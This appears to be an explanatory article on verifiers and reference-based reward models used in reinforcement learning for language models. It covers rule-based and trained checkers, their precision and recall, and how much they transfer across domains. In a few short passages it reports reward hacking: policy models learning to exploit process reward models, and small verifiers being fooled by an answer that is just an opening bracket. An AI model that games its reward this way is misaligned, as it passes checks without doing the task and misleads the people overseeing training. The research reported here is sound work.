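# Reward models that check answers against a reference: training in one domain and transfer to others

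## What does a reward model with a reference answer do?

Reinforcement learning is one of the last stages in building a large language model. The model writes responses, something outside it scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is called the reward, and the model being trained is called the policy model. For general chat, developers usually get the score from a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences. People pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to predict their choice.

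Responses to mathematics problems and exam questions can be scored more directly, because the correct answers are already known. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Tülu 3*. They kept the usual training objective but replaced the preference-trained reward model with a function that checks correctness. For grade-school word problems, the function compared the last number in the response with the stored answer.

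A last-number check doesn't work when the answer is a formula or a phrase. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives the example of a² − 4 and (a + 2)(a − 2), which look different but can both be correct answers to the same problem. The Kimi team trained a second language model to compare answers like these.

A verifier takes a question, a reference answer (the known correct one) and a response, and returns a verdict on the response. A rule-based verifier is a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference by string matching or symbolic algebra. A trained verifier, also known as a reference-based reward model, is a language model fine-tuned for the comparison. A prompted verifier is a general language model that is instructed to make the comparison, without fine-tuning for it. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang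 and colleagues, 2025) notes that DeepSeek used rules to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, partly to keep the model from gaming the reward, while ByteDance used a model-based verifier for Seed1.5-Thinking.

### One pass through the training loop

One question that fits the Kimi example is "If you cut a 2-by-2 square out of one corner of a square with sides of length a, what area is left?" The dataset pairs this question with its reference answer, a² − 4. The training software draws the pair, and the policy model writes several responses without seeing the reference. Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, sampled four responses per question when they collected data for their verifier.

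Suppose the four responses end in a² − 4, (a + 2)(a − 2), (a − 2)² and a² − 2. The verifier compares each with the reference by computing r(x, a, y), in the notation of Su and colleagues, where x is the question, a is the reference answer (not the side of the square) and y is the response. An accurate verifier returns 1, 1, 0 and 0. Some verifiers instead return a soft reward, a score between 0 and 1 taken from the probability they assign to "correct".

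The algorithm then updates the policy model. A common method, a variant of which the Kimi team used, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. The average here is 0.5, so the two right responses get +0.5 and the two wrong ones get −0.5. The algorithm changes the policy model's parameters to make responses with positive numbers more probable and responses with negative numbers less probable. The software then draws the next question.

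Over many such passes the algorithm tries to maximise the expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,a,y)\,\big]$$

θ is the policy model's parameters, D is the dataset of questions with their reference answers, and π_θ(· | x) is the probabilities that the policy model gives to the possible responses to x. The goal is to find the parameters that give the highest average reward when the policy model answers questions drawn at random from D. With a verifier that returns only 0 or 1, J is the share of responses that the verifier accepts. This share equals the policy model's true accuracy only if the verifier makes no mistakes or its mistakes cancel out.

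The algorithm climbs towards a higher J by following its gradient, which Su and colleagues write as

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,a,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

The second factor is the direction in parameter space that makes response y more likely, and the reward determines how far to move in that direction. The algorithm uses only the number the verifier outputs, so the verifier can be a short program or a language model with billions of parameters.

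Lambert and colleagues also subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy model drifts too far from the model it started as. Su and colleagues tried a similar penalty and saw no clear gain.

### Wrong verdicts and how to count them

Suppose the verifier only compares strings. It accepts a² − 4 and rejects the other three responses. The average reward falls to 0.25, and (a + 2)(a − 2) now gets −0.25, the same as the two wrong answers. Training pushes the policy model away from a right answer because of its form. A right answer that the verifier rejects is called a false negative. If the verifier had instead accepted (a − 2)², which would be a false positive, the update would have made a wrong answer more likely.

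Researchers count both errors in a static test, without training a policy model. The test uses a fixed set of responses that people have marked right or wrong. The table gives invented counts for a verifier tested on 1,000 responses.

| Invented counts | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response is right | 240 | 60 (false negatives) | 300 |
| Response is wrong | 40 (false positives) | 660 | 700 |
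| Total | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of accepted responses that are right, here 240 out of 280, or about 86%. Recall is the share of right responses that the verifier accepts, here 240 out of 300, or 80%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, here 90%, which is higher than both.

It looks better because most of the responses are wrong and the verifier mostly says no. A verifier that rejected everything would reach 70% accuracy on these counts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement between two judges, p_o, and sets it against p_e, the agreement they would reach by chance if each kept its own rate of acceptance:

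$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In the table, the observed agreement is 0.90. The verifier accepts 28% of responses, and 30% of all responses are correct, so chance agreement is 0.28 × 0.30 + 0.72 × 0.70 = 0.588. Kappa is then 0.312 / 0.412, or about 0.76. The verifier that rejects everything gets a kappa of zero. Su and colleagues treat values of 0.81 or higher as almost perfect agreement. They also use kappa to compare two language models. A high value there shows only that the models agree, and both could be making the same mistakes, so Su and colleagues also checked 500 verdicts against human annotators.

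Accuracy can be misleading on real test sets too. VerifyBench-Hard, the harder of two sets that Yan and colleagues built, holds 291 right responses and 709 wrong ones, so a verifier that rejected everything would score 70.9%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, prompted to act as a verifier, scored 72.6%. Yan and colleagues chose responses on which strong models disagreed, so this score doesn't indicate everyday performance. On their ordinary set, where half the responses are right and half are wrong, GPT-4o scored 93.2%.

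### Reward models that see no reference

Before RLVR, "verifier" meant a model that judged solutions without seeing the known answer. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems, and trained a verifier that took a problem and a candidate solution and returned the probability that the solution was correct. The researchers used known answers only to make the training labels. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and marked each one by whether it reached the right final answer. At test time, the verifier ranked 100 new solutions to each problem, and the researchers kept the top one. This improved results about as much as they would have expected from using a language model 30 times larger.

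Later work, such as *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023), calls this an outcome reward model. Such a model must either work out whether a solution is sound or rely on surface signs that tend to accompany right answers. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that their verifier relied more on coarse heuristics than on thorough checking, because it stayed effective even when it was much smaller than the model whose solutions it ranked. They also found that drawing more solutions helped only up to about 400 per problem. Beyond that, results got worse, which they attributed to large pools containing wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

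A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning, not just the end. This is appealing because a reward of zero on a two-page derivation doesn't show which line went wrong. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues compared reward models trained on step labels with ones trained on outcomes by having each pick the best of 500 solutions. The models trained on step labels did better at every training set size. However, step labels from people are expensive, and *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attempts to do without them. A process reward model is also learned and has no reference answer to check against. According to *VeriGate* (2026), it can therefore be biased or badly calibrated, and the policy model can learn to exploit it.

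The terms "outcome reward" and "false positive" are each used in two ways. Recent texts such as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use "outcome reward" for any reward based on the final answer, including one that comes from a check against a reference, but an outcome reward model in the GSM8K sense has no reference. Cobbe and colleagues and the Kimi team use "false positive" for a response that reaches the right final answer by faulty reasoning. A verifier that compares final answers will accept such a response, which is correct by its own standard. To address this, the Kimi team dropped multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions, and for general question answering they also removed any question whose answer a model could guess within eight attempts without reasoning. In what follows, a false positive is always a wrong final answer that the verifier accepted.

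### Comparing instead of solving

To judge the answer (a + 2)(a − 2) without a reference, a model has to work out the area itself. If it has the reference answer, a² − 4, it only has to multiply out the brackets and see that the terms in 2a cancel, leaving a² − 4. The check would be the same school algebra even if the question were an olympiad problem that took hours to solve, so a verifier with a reference can be useful on questions it could not answer.

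Yan and colleagues had twelve language models judge the same responses with and without the reference answer in the prompt. Eleven did worse without it, by between 5.6 and 19 percentage points. The twelfth, the smallest Llama model, scored below chance either way. Accuracy for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, so its error rate rose fivefold. Qwen3-4B scored 92.0% with the reference, while Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has almost sixty times as many parameters, scored 80.2% without it. This comparison supports using a small model with reference answers when a verifier has to judge millions of responses during training.

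Judging whether two answers are equivalent is easier than solving the problem, but models still make mistakes. Formulas, such as (a + 2)(a − 2), were among the categories they judged less accurately in tests by Yan and colleagues. Qwen3-32B judged 91.5% of them correctly, GPT-4o 84.6% and Llama-3.3-70B only 67.7%. A typical mistake was to reject the policy model's unsimplified expression because it looked different from the reference, without doing the algebra. Models also rejected lists of correct values that were in a different order from the reference.

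Whether two answers are equivalent also depends on the question. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, which differ in an exact computation but may count as the same in an applied problem where a rounded π is expected. In the running example, if the question had been "expand (a + 2)(a − 2)", a response that just repeated the product would be mathematically equal to the reference but deserve no credit. So the verifier needs the question as well as the two answers, and some ability to judge what the question requires.

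The method also depends on a correct answer key. If the dataset wrongly listed a² − 2 as the reference, even a flawless verifier would reject every correct response. Many tasks have no answer key. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) deals with cases in which an exact reference is unavailable or insufficient and the reward has to come from the prompt and the response alone.

### What "domain" means

Researchers use the word "domain" loosely. Lambert and colleagues count mathematics and precise instruction following as two domains, and note that how to extract and check an answer depends on the domain. Su and colleagues use the word for academic subjects, and sorted college exam questions into 48 of them, including basic medicine, law and religious studies. Yan and colleagues have three domains, for general, logical and mathematical reasoning, and separately label the type of answer as a number, an expression,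 a multiple-choice option or a string of text.

Below, "domain" means the subject of the question, as distinct from the format of the answer and the policy model that wrote the response. These three tend to change together, which makes transfer results hard to interpret. A verifier trained on geometry may judge a mechanics answer such as a² − 4 well only because geometry answers can take the same form. If it does badly on a history question with a four-word answer, the change of subject may have little to do with it, because the answer format has changed too.

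## When do fixed rules fail to compare answers?

Plain string comparison misses correct answers written in a different form from the reference, like (a + 2)(a − 2), so better rule-based verifiers do some algebra before comparing. An example is Math-Verify, a free library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released language models. Its documentation, reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, lists three steps: extract the answer, convert it to a common form in SymPy (a Python library for symbolic algebra), and compare it with the reference. Programs like this also clean up the answer, which adds a fourth step where an error can cause a correct answer to be rejected.

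### From response to verdict

Take a response that ends "so the remaining area is \boxed{(a+2)(a-2)}". The \boxed command belongs to LaTeX, the typesetting language in which models write formulas, and training prompts often ask for the final answer inside it. The program finds the box and copies out the contents. A parser turns the characters into an expression, here a product of two sums. Normalisation removes whatever has no mathematical meaning, such as extra spacing. For the equality test, the program can subtract the reference and simplify:

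$$(a+2)(a-2) - (a^2-4) = a^2 - 4 - a^2 + 4 = 0$$

The difference is zero, so the response gets a reward of 1.

Extraction fails when the answer isn't where the program looks for it. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how this distorted the company's ranking of open models. The ranking included 1,324 hard mathematics problems, and the old evaluator looked for the answer inside one fixed sentence, "Final answer is … I hope it is correct." A model that wrote "the sum of the infinite geometric series is 7/9" got no credit. DeepSeek's models typically box their answers, which the old evaluator couldn't read either. When Hugging Face switched to Math-Verify and re-evaluated all 3,751 models, the DeepSeek scores almost tripled, and models got credit for 61 more problems on average.

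Parsing errors also caused failures. The old evaluator read the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as 0. If the reference went through the same parser, any other equation ending in "= 0" could have matched it. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) reports that SymPy failed to match −4ni and −4in. The paper attributes this to the order of the symbols and the upright i in one of the two answers. The upright i is the more likely cause, because SymPy ignores the order of ordinary factors once it has parsed a product.

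Units are hard to normalise. The training software of inclusionAI (2025), the open-source AI arm of the Chinese company Ant Group, contains a hand-written list of unit words that includes "mph", "sq m", "degree" and "monkey". "Monkey" is presumably there because most of the list comes from a collection of word problems. If a program deletes such words, 3 ft and 3 miles both become 3, while 45 degrees becomes 45 and no longer equals π/4. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show a rule-based verifier rejecting 45° when the reference answer was π/4, on a question that asked for an angle.

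To test equality, inclusionAI's code tries several comparisons in turn: identical strings, the same multiple-choice letter, numerical equality and finally symbolic equality. A numerical test with some tolerance accepts 0.333333 as equal to 1/3. Fixed rules still miss some equivalent answers in less common notation. In another case from Huang and colleagues, the reference was C_n^4, the number of ways to choose four things from n, and the verifier rejected the same quantity written as n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24.

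The verdict can depend on which software a developer has installed. The mathematics reward in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, calls Math-Verify if it is installed and otherwise strips whitespace and compares the strings. The same training script could therefore accept (a + 2)(a − 2) on one computer and reject it on another.

Better parsing won't help much with many answers outside mathematics. In ExamQA, a collection of college exam questions from Su and colleagues, one civil engineering reference is "2.67; 1.73", the safety factors of a retaining wall against sliding and against tilting. The order matters here but wouldn't for the two roots of an equation, and a program that doesn't use the question can't tell these cases apart. An agronomy reference is "Production of ATP and [H]". A student could write "adenosine triphosphate" instead, and a parser built for algebra may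 read ATP as three variables multiplied together. A philosophy reference, "denies the decisive role of practice in understanding", contains no mathematical expression to parse.

### How many right answers do rules reject?

Huang and colleagues measured this in a static test, in which language models answered 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets that developers use for reinforcement learning. GPT-4o then labelled whether each answer matched the reference. Its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators (a kappa of 0.93) on a sample of 1,000 answers, which also included some general science.

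The table gives the recall, by dataset, of three rule-based verifiers on responses from one strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The last column is for WebInstruct-Verified, a fifth dataset that covers subjects such as physics and finance.

| Recall | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
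| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Precision was 0.98 or higher everywhere, so nearly all the errors were false negatives. The verl verifier does worst because it relies mainly on string matching and doesn't interpret LaTeX. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang et al., first published in May 2025) reports in its introduction that rules reach an average recall of only 86%, but that figure fits only the verl row. Math-Verify averages 93% on the four mathematics sets. It may do better today, because a newer version, 0.9.0, came out in January 2026, according to PyPI, the index of Python packages.

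They also report that recall falls as the policy model gets stronger. Math-Verify recognised 92% of the right responses from two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and a clearly higher share of those from two ordinary Qwen models. They attribute this to the harder questions, which only the stronger models solve and which have more complicated answers. This makes sense, because recall counts only right responses, so a question that a weak model gets wrong can't produce a false negative, however badly the rules would have handled the correct answer. But four models are weak evidence for a trend, and the two stronger ones are also the ones that write long chains of reasoning, so they may format their answers differently.

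The same notation fails every time, so the correct answers that fixed rules reject are not scattered at random. If they were, a recall of 0.88 might be tolerable in training. Suppose the reference is C_n^4 and the policy model always writes out the product. All four of its responses get a reward of 0, so the group average is also 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. If one response happens to use the reference's notation, training favours it over the other three, although all four are correct, and the model learns notation instead of combinatorics.

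### More training questions, worse results

Su and colleagues studied the effect of adding more training questions that are poorly suited to rules. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on between 20,000 and 100,000 questions from ExamQA and tested it on questions from the same collection. One series of runs used a rule to compute the reward, and the other used a 7-billion-parameter verifier that they had trained on a larger model's verdicts.

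With the trained verifier, accuracy rose from 30.8% at 20,000 questions to 35.0% at 100,000. With the rule, it started at 26.2% and fell with every increase in data, to 24.0%, 20.1%, 18.0% and finally 16.9%. The model had scored 15.0% before this training, so the largest rule-based run improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

This is strong evidence against one rule, exact match on the final answer. Su and colleagues did not use Math-Verify in these runs. A symbolic verifier like that would have accepted some correct numerical answers that exact match rejected, but probably few of the phrases from law or medicine. Reference answers in ExamQA average about four words, against 1 word in GSM8K and 1.3 in MATH, and two people rarely word an answer of that length identically.

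The gap between the two curves probably overstates the benefit of better verdicts. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct graded the test answers, and the trained verifier had learned to copy its verdicts, so the grading may favour policy models trained with that verifier. Soft rewards also contribute to the gap. In the main experiments, on 30,000 questions, one training algorithm reached 24.2% with exact match, 27.3% with the trained verifier's yes-or-no verdicts and 31.2% with its soft rewards. More than half of the total gain came from switching to soft rewards.

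Neither point explains why the rule-based curve goes down. Su and colleagues attribute the decline to the rule's failure to adapt as the data grows, but they did not isolate a cause. If each run went through its data once, as in the main experiments, more questions also meant more updates. The policy model may have deteriorated because it trained for longer on a bad signal. In that case, repeating 20,000 questions five times could have done similar damage.

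### Numbers and mathematical objects

Aggarwal and colleagues kept to mathematics and physics and varied the form of the answer. They trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on two datasets. DeepScaleR consists of competition problems, mostly with numerical answers. The Principia Collection, which they built, has 248,748 graduate-level problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. For each dataset they tried three sources of reward: Math-Verify; general-verifier, a trained verifier with 1.5 billion parameters; and GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model prompted to act as the judge. The table gives the policy model's average score over a range of mathematics and science benchmarks, which was 13.31 before training.

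| Source of reward | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Principia Collection |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 28.67 | 16.30 |
| general-verifier | 29.93 | 9.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.45 | 31.80 |

On DeepScaleR, the best and worst verifiers are less than two points apart, but on the Principia Collection, whether training works depends on the verifier. Training there with Math-Verify lowered the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 12.5 to 5.52. Bad rewards on matrices and piecewise functions had made the model worse even at AIME problems, which have whole-number answers that any rule can check.

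Training with general-verifier gave even worse results, so replacing rules with a learned judge doesn't guarantee improvement. The comparison also somewhat favours GPT-OSS-120B, because that model wrote the Principia problems and its majority answers became the references, so it was judging responses against answers in its own style. However, the benchmark problems came from other sources, and the gain over Math-Verify appears on every benchmark, so this advantage is unlikely to explain a 15-point difference.

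Fixed rules may also be less precise when answers are complicated. Aggarwal and colleagues collected answers on which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, half accepted by Math-Verify and half by o3, and had people judge each one. The annotators agreed on 168 answers. Math-Verify had accepted 93 of these, but the annotators judged only 5 of the 93 to be right. Because the sample contains only disagreements, it can't be used to estimate how often Math-Verify accepts wrong answers in general. It does show that the near-perfect precision Huang and colleagues found in their tests may not hold for complicated answers.

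### When is a learned judge worth its cost?

Rules are good enough for most purposes if the answers are numbers, option letters or short expressions and the policy model reliably puts them where the program reads them. Rules run in a fraction of the time a language model needs, and a more accurate judge improves the trained model only slightly. Huang and colleagues also trained on DeepScaleR, with a different policy model, and found that adding a small language model to Math-Verify raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, close to the 1.8-point gap between GPT-OSS-120B and Math-Verify in the table. A developer can check whether a dataset is of this sort by reading a few hundred responses that the rules rejected and counting the correct ones.

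In between, it makes sense to combine rules with a language model. Huang and colleagues used the language model only on responses that Math-Verify had rejected, which added about a quarter to training time. How much computation this saves depends on the rules' recall. If 60% of the responses are right, rules with a recall of 0.93 accept about 56% of all responses and leave 44% for the model. With Math-Verify's recall of 0.47 on WebInstruct-Verified, the model has to judge 72%. The extra computation is easier to justify there, because rules alone would reject more than half of the right answers.

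This combination can only repair false negatives, because a wrong matrix that the rules accept is never passed to the language model. For answers like those in the Principia Collection, it is safer to drop the rules and use a strong judge on every response.

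## How were mathematics verifiers trained, and what did 800,000 labels buy?

Judging every response with a language model only makes sense if the model is accurate and needs little compute, so several developers have trained models specifically for the job. *Kimi k1.5*, a January 2025 report from Moonshot AI, describes two verifiers that the company trained for mathematics, which check answers in different ways.

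The Kimi team's first reward model, the Classic RM, outputs a single number that indicates whether the response is correct. The team fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples. The second, the Chain-of-Thought RM, writes out its reasoning step by step, then gives its judgement in JSON, a text format that other software can read reliably. For this model, the team collected about 800,000 examples with the reasoning written out. In manual spot checks, the Classic RM reached an accuracy of about 84.4 and the Chain-of-Thought RM 98.5, presumably per cent. The team used the Chain-of-Thought RM for reinforcement learning.

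These datasets are large for such a narrow task. Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned the main model on about a million text examples, including 200,000 on mathematics and science. It trained each verifier on 800,000 examples, four times the mathematics and science total, just to compare answers.

### Two ways to produce a verdict

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which it normally uses to predict the next token. A scalar verifier such as the Classic RM instead uses a small function, the value head, to turn a hidden state into one number. *Design of Chain-of-Thought in Math Problem Solving* (2023) describes a common version, a linear classifier on the hidden state of the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole input. The 2023 model judged solutions without a reference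 answer, but adding one changes only the input.

If h is the last hidden state, and w and b are numbers that the model learns in training, the verifier's probability that the response is correct is

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Each training example has a label c, which is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. The usual loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is binary cross-entropy:

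$$L_{\text{scalar}} = -\big[\,c \log p + (1-c)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

For a correct response, a verifier that outputs p = 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one that outputs 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. Confident mistakes therefore influence training the most.

*Kimi k1.5* doesn't give the loss for either verifier. Developers typically train reward models for reasoning as binary classifiers, according to *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025), and right-or-wrong labels fit binary cross-entropy more directly than a loss that compares two responses. But the Kimi team says it drew on InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose reward model learned from people's rankings of responses, so the team could have used a comparison loss.

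A reasoning verifier keeps the ordinary output of a language model. Its training example consists of the question x, the reference answer a and the response y, followed by a target text with tokens v₁ to v_T that contains the reasoning and then the verdict. The standard loss is next-token cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{reasoning}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\phi(v_t \mid x, a, y, v_{<t})$$

Here φ denotes the verifier's parameters and v_{<t} is the part of the target text before token t. The verdict takes up only a few of the T tokens, so most of the loss comes from imitating the reasoning.

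In the running example, a scalar verifier has to establish that (a + 2)(a − 2) equals a² − 4 in a single pass through the network. A reasoning verifier can write out the expansion first, then refer back to it when comparing the two expressions. This takes longer, because a judgement of 200 tokens needs 200 passes in sequence.

### Why 84.4% accuracy is worse than it sounds

Suppose the policy model is working on hard questions and only 10% of its responses are right. Suppose also that the verifier's errors are symmetric, which means that it misjudges right and wrong responses equally often. This is an assumption, since *Kimi k1.5* doesn't separate false positives from false negatives. If s is the share of right responses and q is the verifier's accuracy, the share of accepted responses that are right is

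$$\text{precision} = \frac{sq}{sq + (1-s)(1-q)}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 responses, of which 100 are right.

| Expected counts | 84.4% accuracy | 98.5% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right responses accepted | 84.4 | 98.5 |
| Wrong responses accepted | 140.4 | 13.5 |
| Share of accepted responses that are right | 38% | 88% |

Most of the responses that the less accurate verifier accepts are wrong. If half the responses were right, precision would equal accuracy, which is 84.4% for the less accurate verifier and 98.5% for the other. The difference between the two verifiers therefore matters most on questions that the policy model usually gets wrong.

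Low precision doesn't necessarily make training fail. If A is the policy model's true accuracy, its average reward under symmetric errors is

$$J = qA + (1-q)(1-A) = (1-q) + (2q-1)A$$

The policy model's reward J rises with its true accuracy A as long as q is above one half. Each percentage point of true accuracy gained raises the reward by 0.69 points with the Classic RM and 0.97 with the Chain-of-Thought RM. On average, then, even the Classic RM pushes training in the right direction, but less strongly.

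This derivation assumes that errors are equally likely on all responses of the same kind, which is false when a verifier fails on particular notations. Even random errors do more harm on individual questions than the average suggests. If all four responses to a question are wrong and errors are independent, a verifier with 84.4% accuracy accepts at least one of them 49% of the time, compared with 6% at 98.5% accuracy. When the verifier accepts some but not all of the four, the update makes a wrong answer more likely.

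### Did the reasoning make the difference?

The two Kimi verifiers had roughly equal numbers of examples, so the number of labels can't explain the 14-point gap between them. The written reasoning is the obvious explanation, because a model can learn more from several lines of algebra than from a single right-or-wrong label. Other differences in training or testing may also have contributed. The team says it fine-tuned the Kimi model to make the Chain-of-Thought RM, but it doesn't name the model underneath the Classic RM or say whether both spot checks used the same responses.

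The team also doesn't give the size of the spot checks. If each covered 200 responses, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 79% to 89% for the Classic RM and about 96% to 99.5% for the Chain-of-Thought RM. The gap would be far too large to be due to chance, but the Chain-of-Thought RM's accuracy would still be quite uncertain. In the example where 10% of responses are right, its interval corresponds to a precision between 71% and 96%.

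ByteDance reports a similar gap. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) describes Seed-Verifier, a language model that follows principles written by people and answers "YES" if the response is essentially equivalent to the reference and "NO" otherwise. The description doesn't mention fine-tuning for the task. ByteDance then trained a second model, Seed-Thinking-Verifier, to reason in detail before giving its verdict. On 456 hand-labelled samples, Seed-Verifier scored 82.7% and Seed-Thinking-Verifier 99.3%, which works out to 79 errors against 3.

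The choice of samples makes Seed-Verifier look worse than it usually is, because ByteDance picked them from cases that Seed-Verifier judged inconsistently. For example, it sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected the pair 2¹⁹ and 524288, which are equal. On training examples the two verifiers were much closer, at over 98% and over 99%. So reasoning, at least in this case, helps mostly on a minority of awkward answers.

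ByteDance also trained its reasoning verifier differently from Moonshot AI. It treated judging as another task with a checkable result and optimised it together with mathematics problems. In this kind of training, the verifier writes its own reasoning and is rewarded when its verdict matches the label. This requires labels showing which responses are right, but not hundreds of thousands of written comparisons for the verifier to imitate. ByteDance doesn't say how many labelled responses it used.

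ByteDance also edited the questions to make the answers easier to verify. Its dataset had 100,000 science and mathematics problems, mostly mathematics. It turned multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones and changed some mathematics problems so that the answer would be an integer where possible. It acknowledges that Seed-Thinking-Verifier's reasoning uses a significant amount of GPU time but considers the more accurate rewards worth it.

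Other developers have also chosen verifiers that reason before judging. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) uses a set of human-labelled responses to compare rules, a model that directly outputs "True" or "False", and a model that reasons first. The developers used the reasoning model for science and mathematics. One advantage they mention is that its written reasons help them improve it. For example, if the reasons show that the model rejected a correct answer because it mishandled a unit, a developer can tell what kind of example to add, which would not be clear from a score of 0.2.

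Reasoning before giving a verdict doesn't guarantee a better verifier when the training data and base models differ. Huang and colleagues tested several small verifiers on responses that Math-Verify had rejected, which are harder than average. The 0.5-billion-parameter version of xVerify, a family of openly released verifiers that give their verdicts directly, had a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.62, averaged over four mathematics datasets. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, a reasoning verifier that Huang and colleagues trained themselves, is three times as large but had the same recall and a lower precision of 0.73. General-verifier, which is also 1.5B and reasons first, did better than both, with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.86. Both general-verifier and xVerify were trained on larger models' judgements across many subjects.

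Researchers also disagree about whether reasoning protects against reward hacking. ByteDance argues that detailed reasoning makes a verifier harder to exploit, but Huang and colleagues found that small reasoning verifiers were easier to fool than xVerify, even with an answer that was just an opening bracket.

### Does mathematics need 800,000 labels?

*Kimi k1.5* reports that the team collected 800,000 examples to train its mathematics verifier, but it does not show that a verifier needs that many. To show this, the team would have had to train the same model on, say, 10,000, 50,000 and 200,000 examples and find that its accuracy was still too low. The report's main text contains no such learning curve. Its ablations, the experiments that change one part of a system at a time, cover the policy model's size and response length, the use of negative gradients and the order of training questions.

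The main text also doesn't say where the labels came from. At one minute per verdict, people would need more than 13,000 hours to label 800,000 responses, and writing out the reasoning would take much longer, so models probably wrote most of the reasoning and perhaps the verdicts too. If so, the figure is a poor guide to how much human work a verifier needs. The main text also omits the number of different questions, which matters because 800,000 responses to 10,000 questions would contain far less variety than one response to each of 800,000 questions.

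The team reports no test of either verifier outside mathematics. Its diagram of the training system lists code, mathematics, K-12 (school subjects) and vision separately under reward models, which suggests that the mathematics verifier judged only mathematics. The main text doesn't compare policy models trained with the two verifiers, so the effect of the extra 14 points on the finished model is unknown. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much a better verifier can help. Its developers replaced Math-Verify with model-based verifiers for science and mathematics, and the policy model did better by an average of 2.0% over 450 training steps.

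### Verifiers with smaller datasets

*HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024), an early example from medicine, used far less data. The researchers started with 192,000 multiple-choice exam questions, removed those that were too easy or had no unique answer, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rest without the answer options. This left 40,000 questions with reference answers. String matching works badly here too, because many conditions have several names.

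Chen and colleagues mainly prompted GPT-4o to act as the verifier, without fine-tuning it. They checked 200 of its verdicts by hand, drawn from the two stages of their training, and found accuracies of 96.5% and 94.5%. A rule that searched the response for the reference answer reached only 70.5% and 74.5%. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as a verifier on 20,000 scored samples, and it was over 90% accurate. They don't say where the scores came from, though GPT-4o's existing verdicts would have been the most convenient source.

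The medical verifier was fine-tuned on 20,000 labels, a fortieth as many as either Kimi verifier, and its accuracy was higher than the Classic RM's. This is a good reason to doubt that verifiers in general need hundreds of thousands of labels. It doesn't show that 20,000 would be enough for mathematics, because the tests were different and recognising two names for a disease takes different skills from expanding a polynomial.

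Huang and colleagues give the most complete recipe for a small mathematics verifier. They took 1,000 questions from DeepScaleR and had a 32-billion-parameter model write eight responses to each. GPT-4o marked each response right or wrong against the reference. A 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, then judged each response eight times. Huang and colleagues discarded duplicates and any judgement that disagreed with GPT-4o's, and fine-tuned the small model on the roughly 20,000 that remained. This method, called rejection fine-tuning, produced R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B.

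There are more training examples here than labels. GPT-4o supplied at most 8,000 verdicts, one for each response, but each verdict could produce several training examples because the small model had reached the same conclusion through differently worded reasoning. Moonshot AI's 800,000 reasoning examples may also have come from a smaller number of verdicts, but this isn't stated in the report.

On responses that Math-Verify had rejected, fine-tuning raised average precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and recall from 0.49 to 0.62. On all responses, the small model's average recall rose from 0.76 to 0.91. Part of this improvement may come from the prompt, which included the question for the fine-tuned model but only the two answers for the original model. The fine-tuned model still missed more than a third of the right answers that Math-Verify had rejected, so a verifier can score well on all responses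 and yet add little to rule-based checking.

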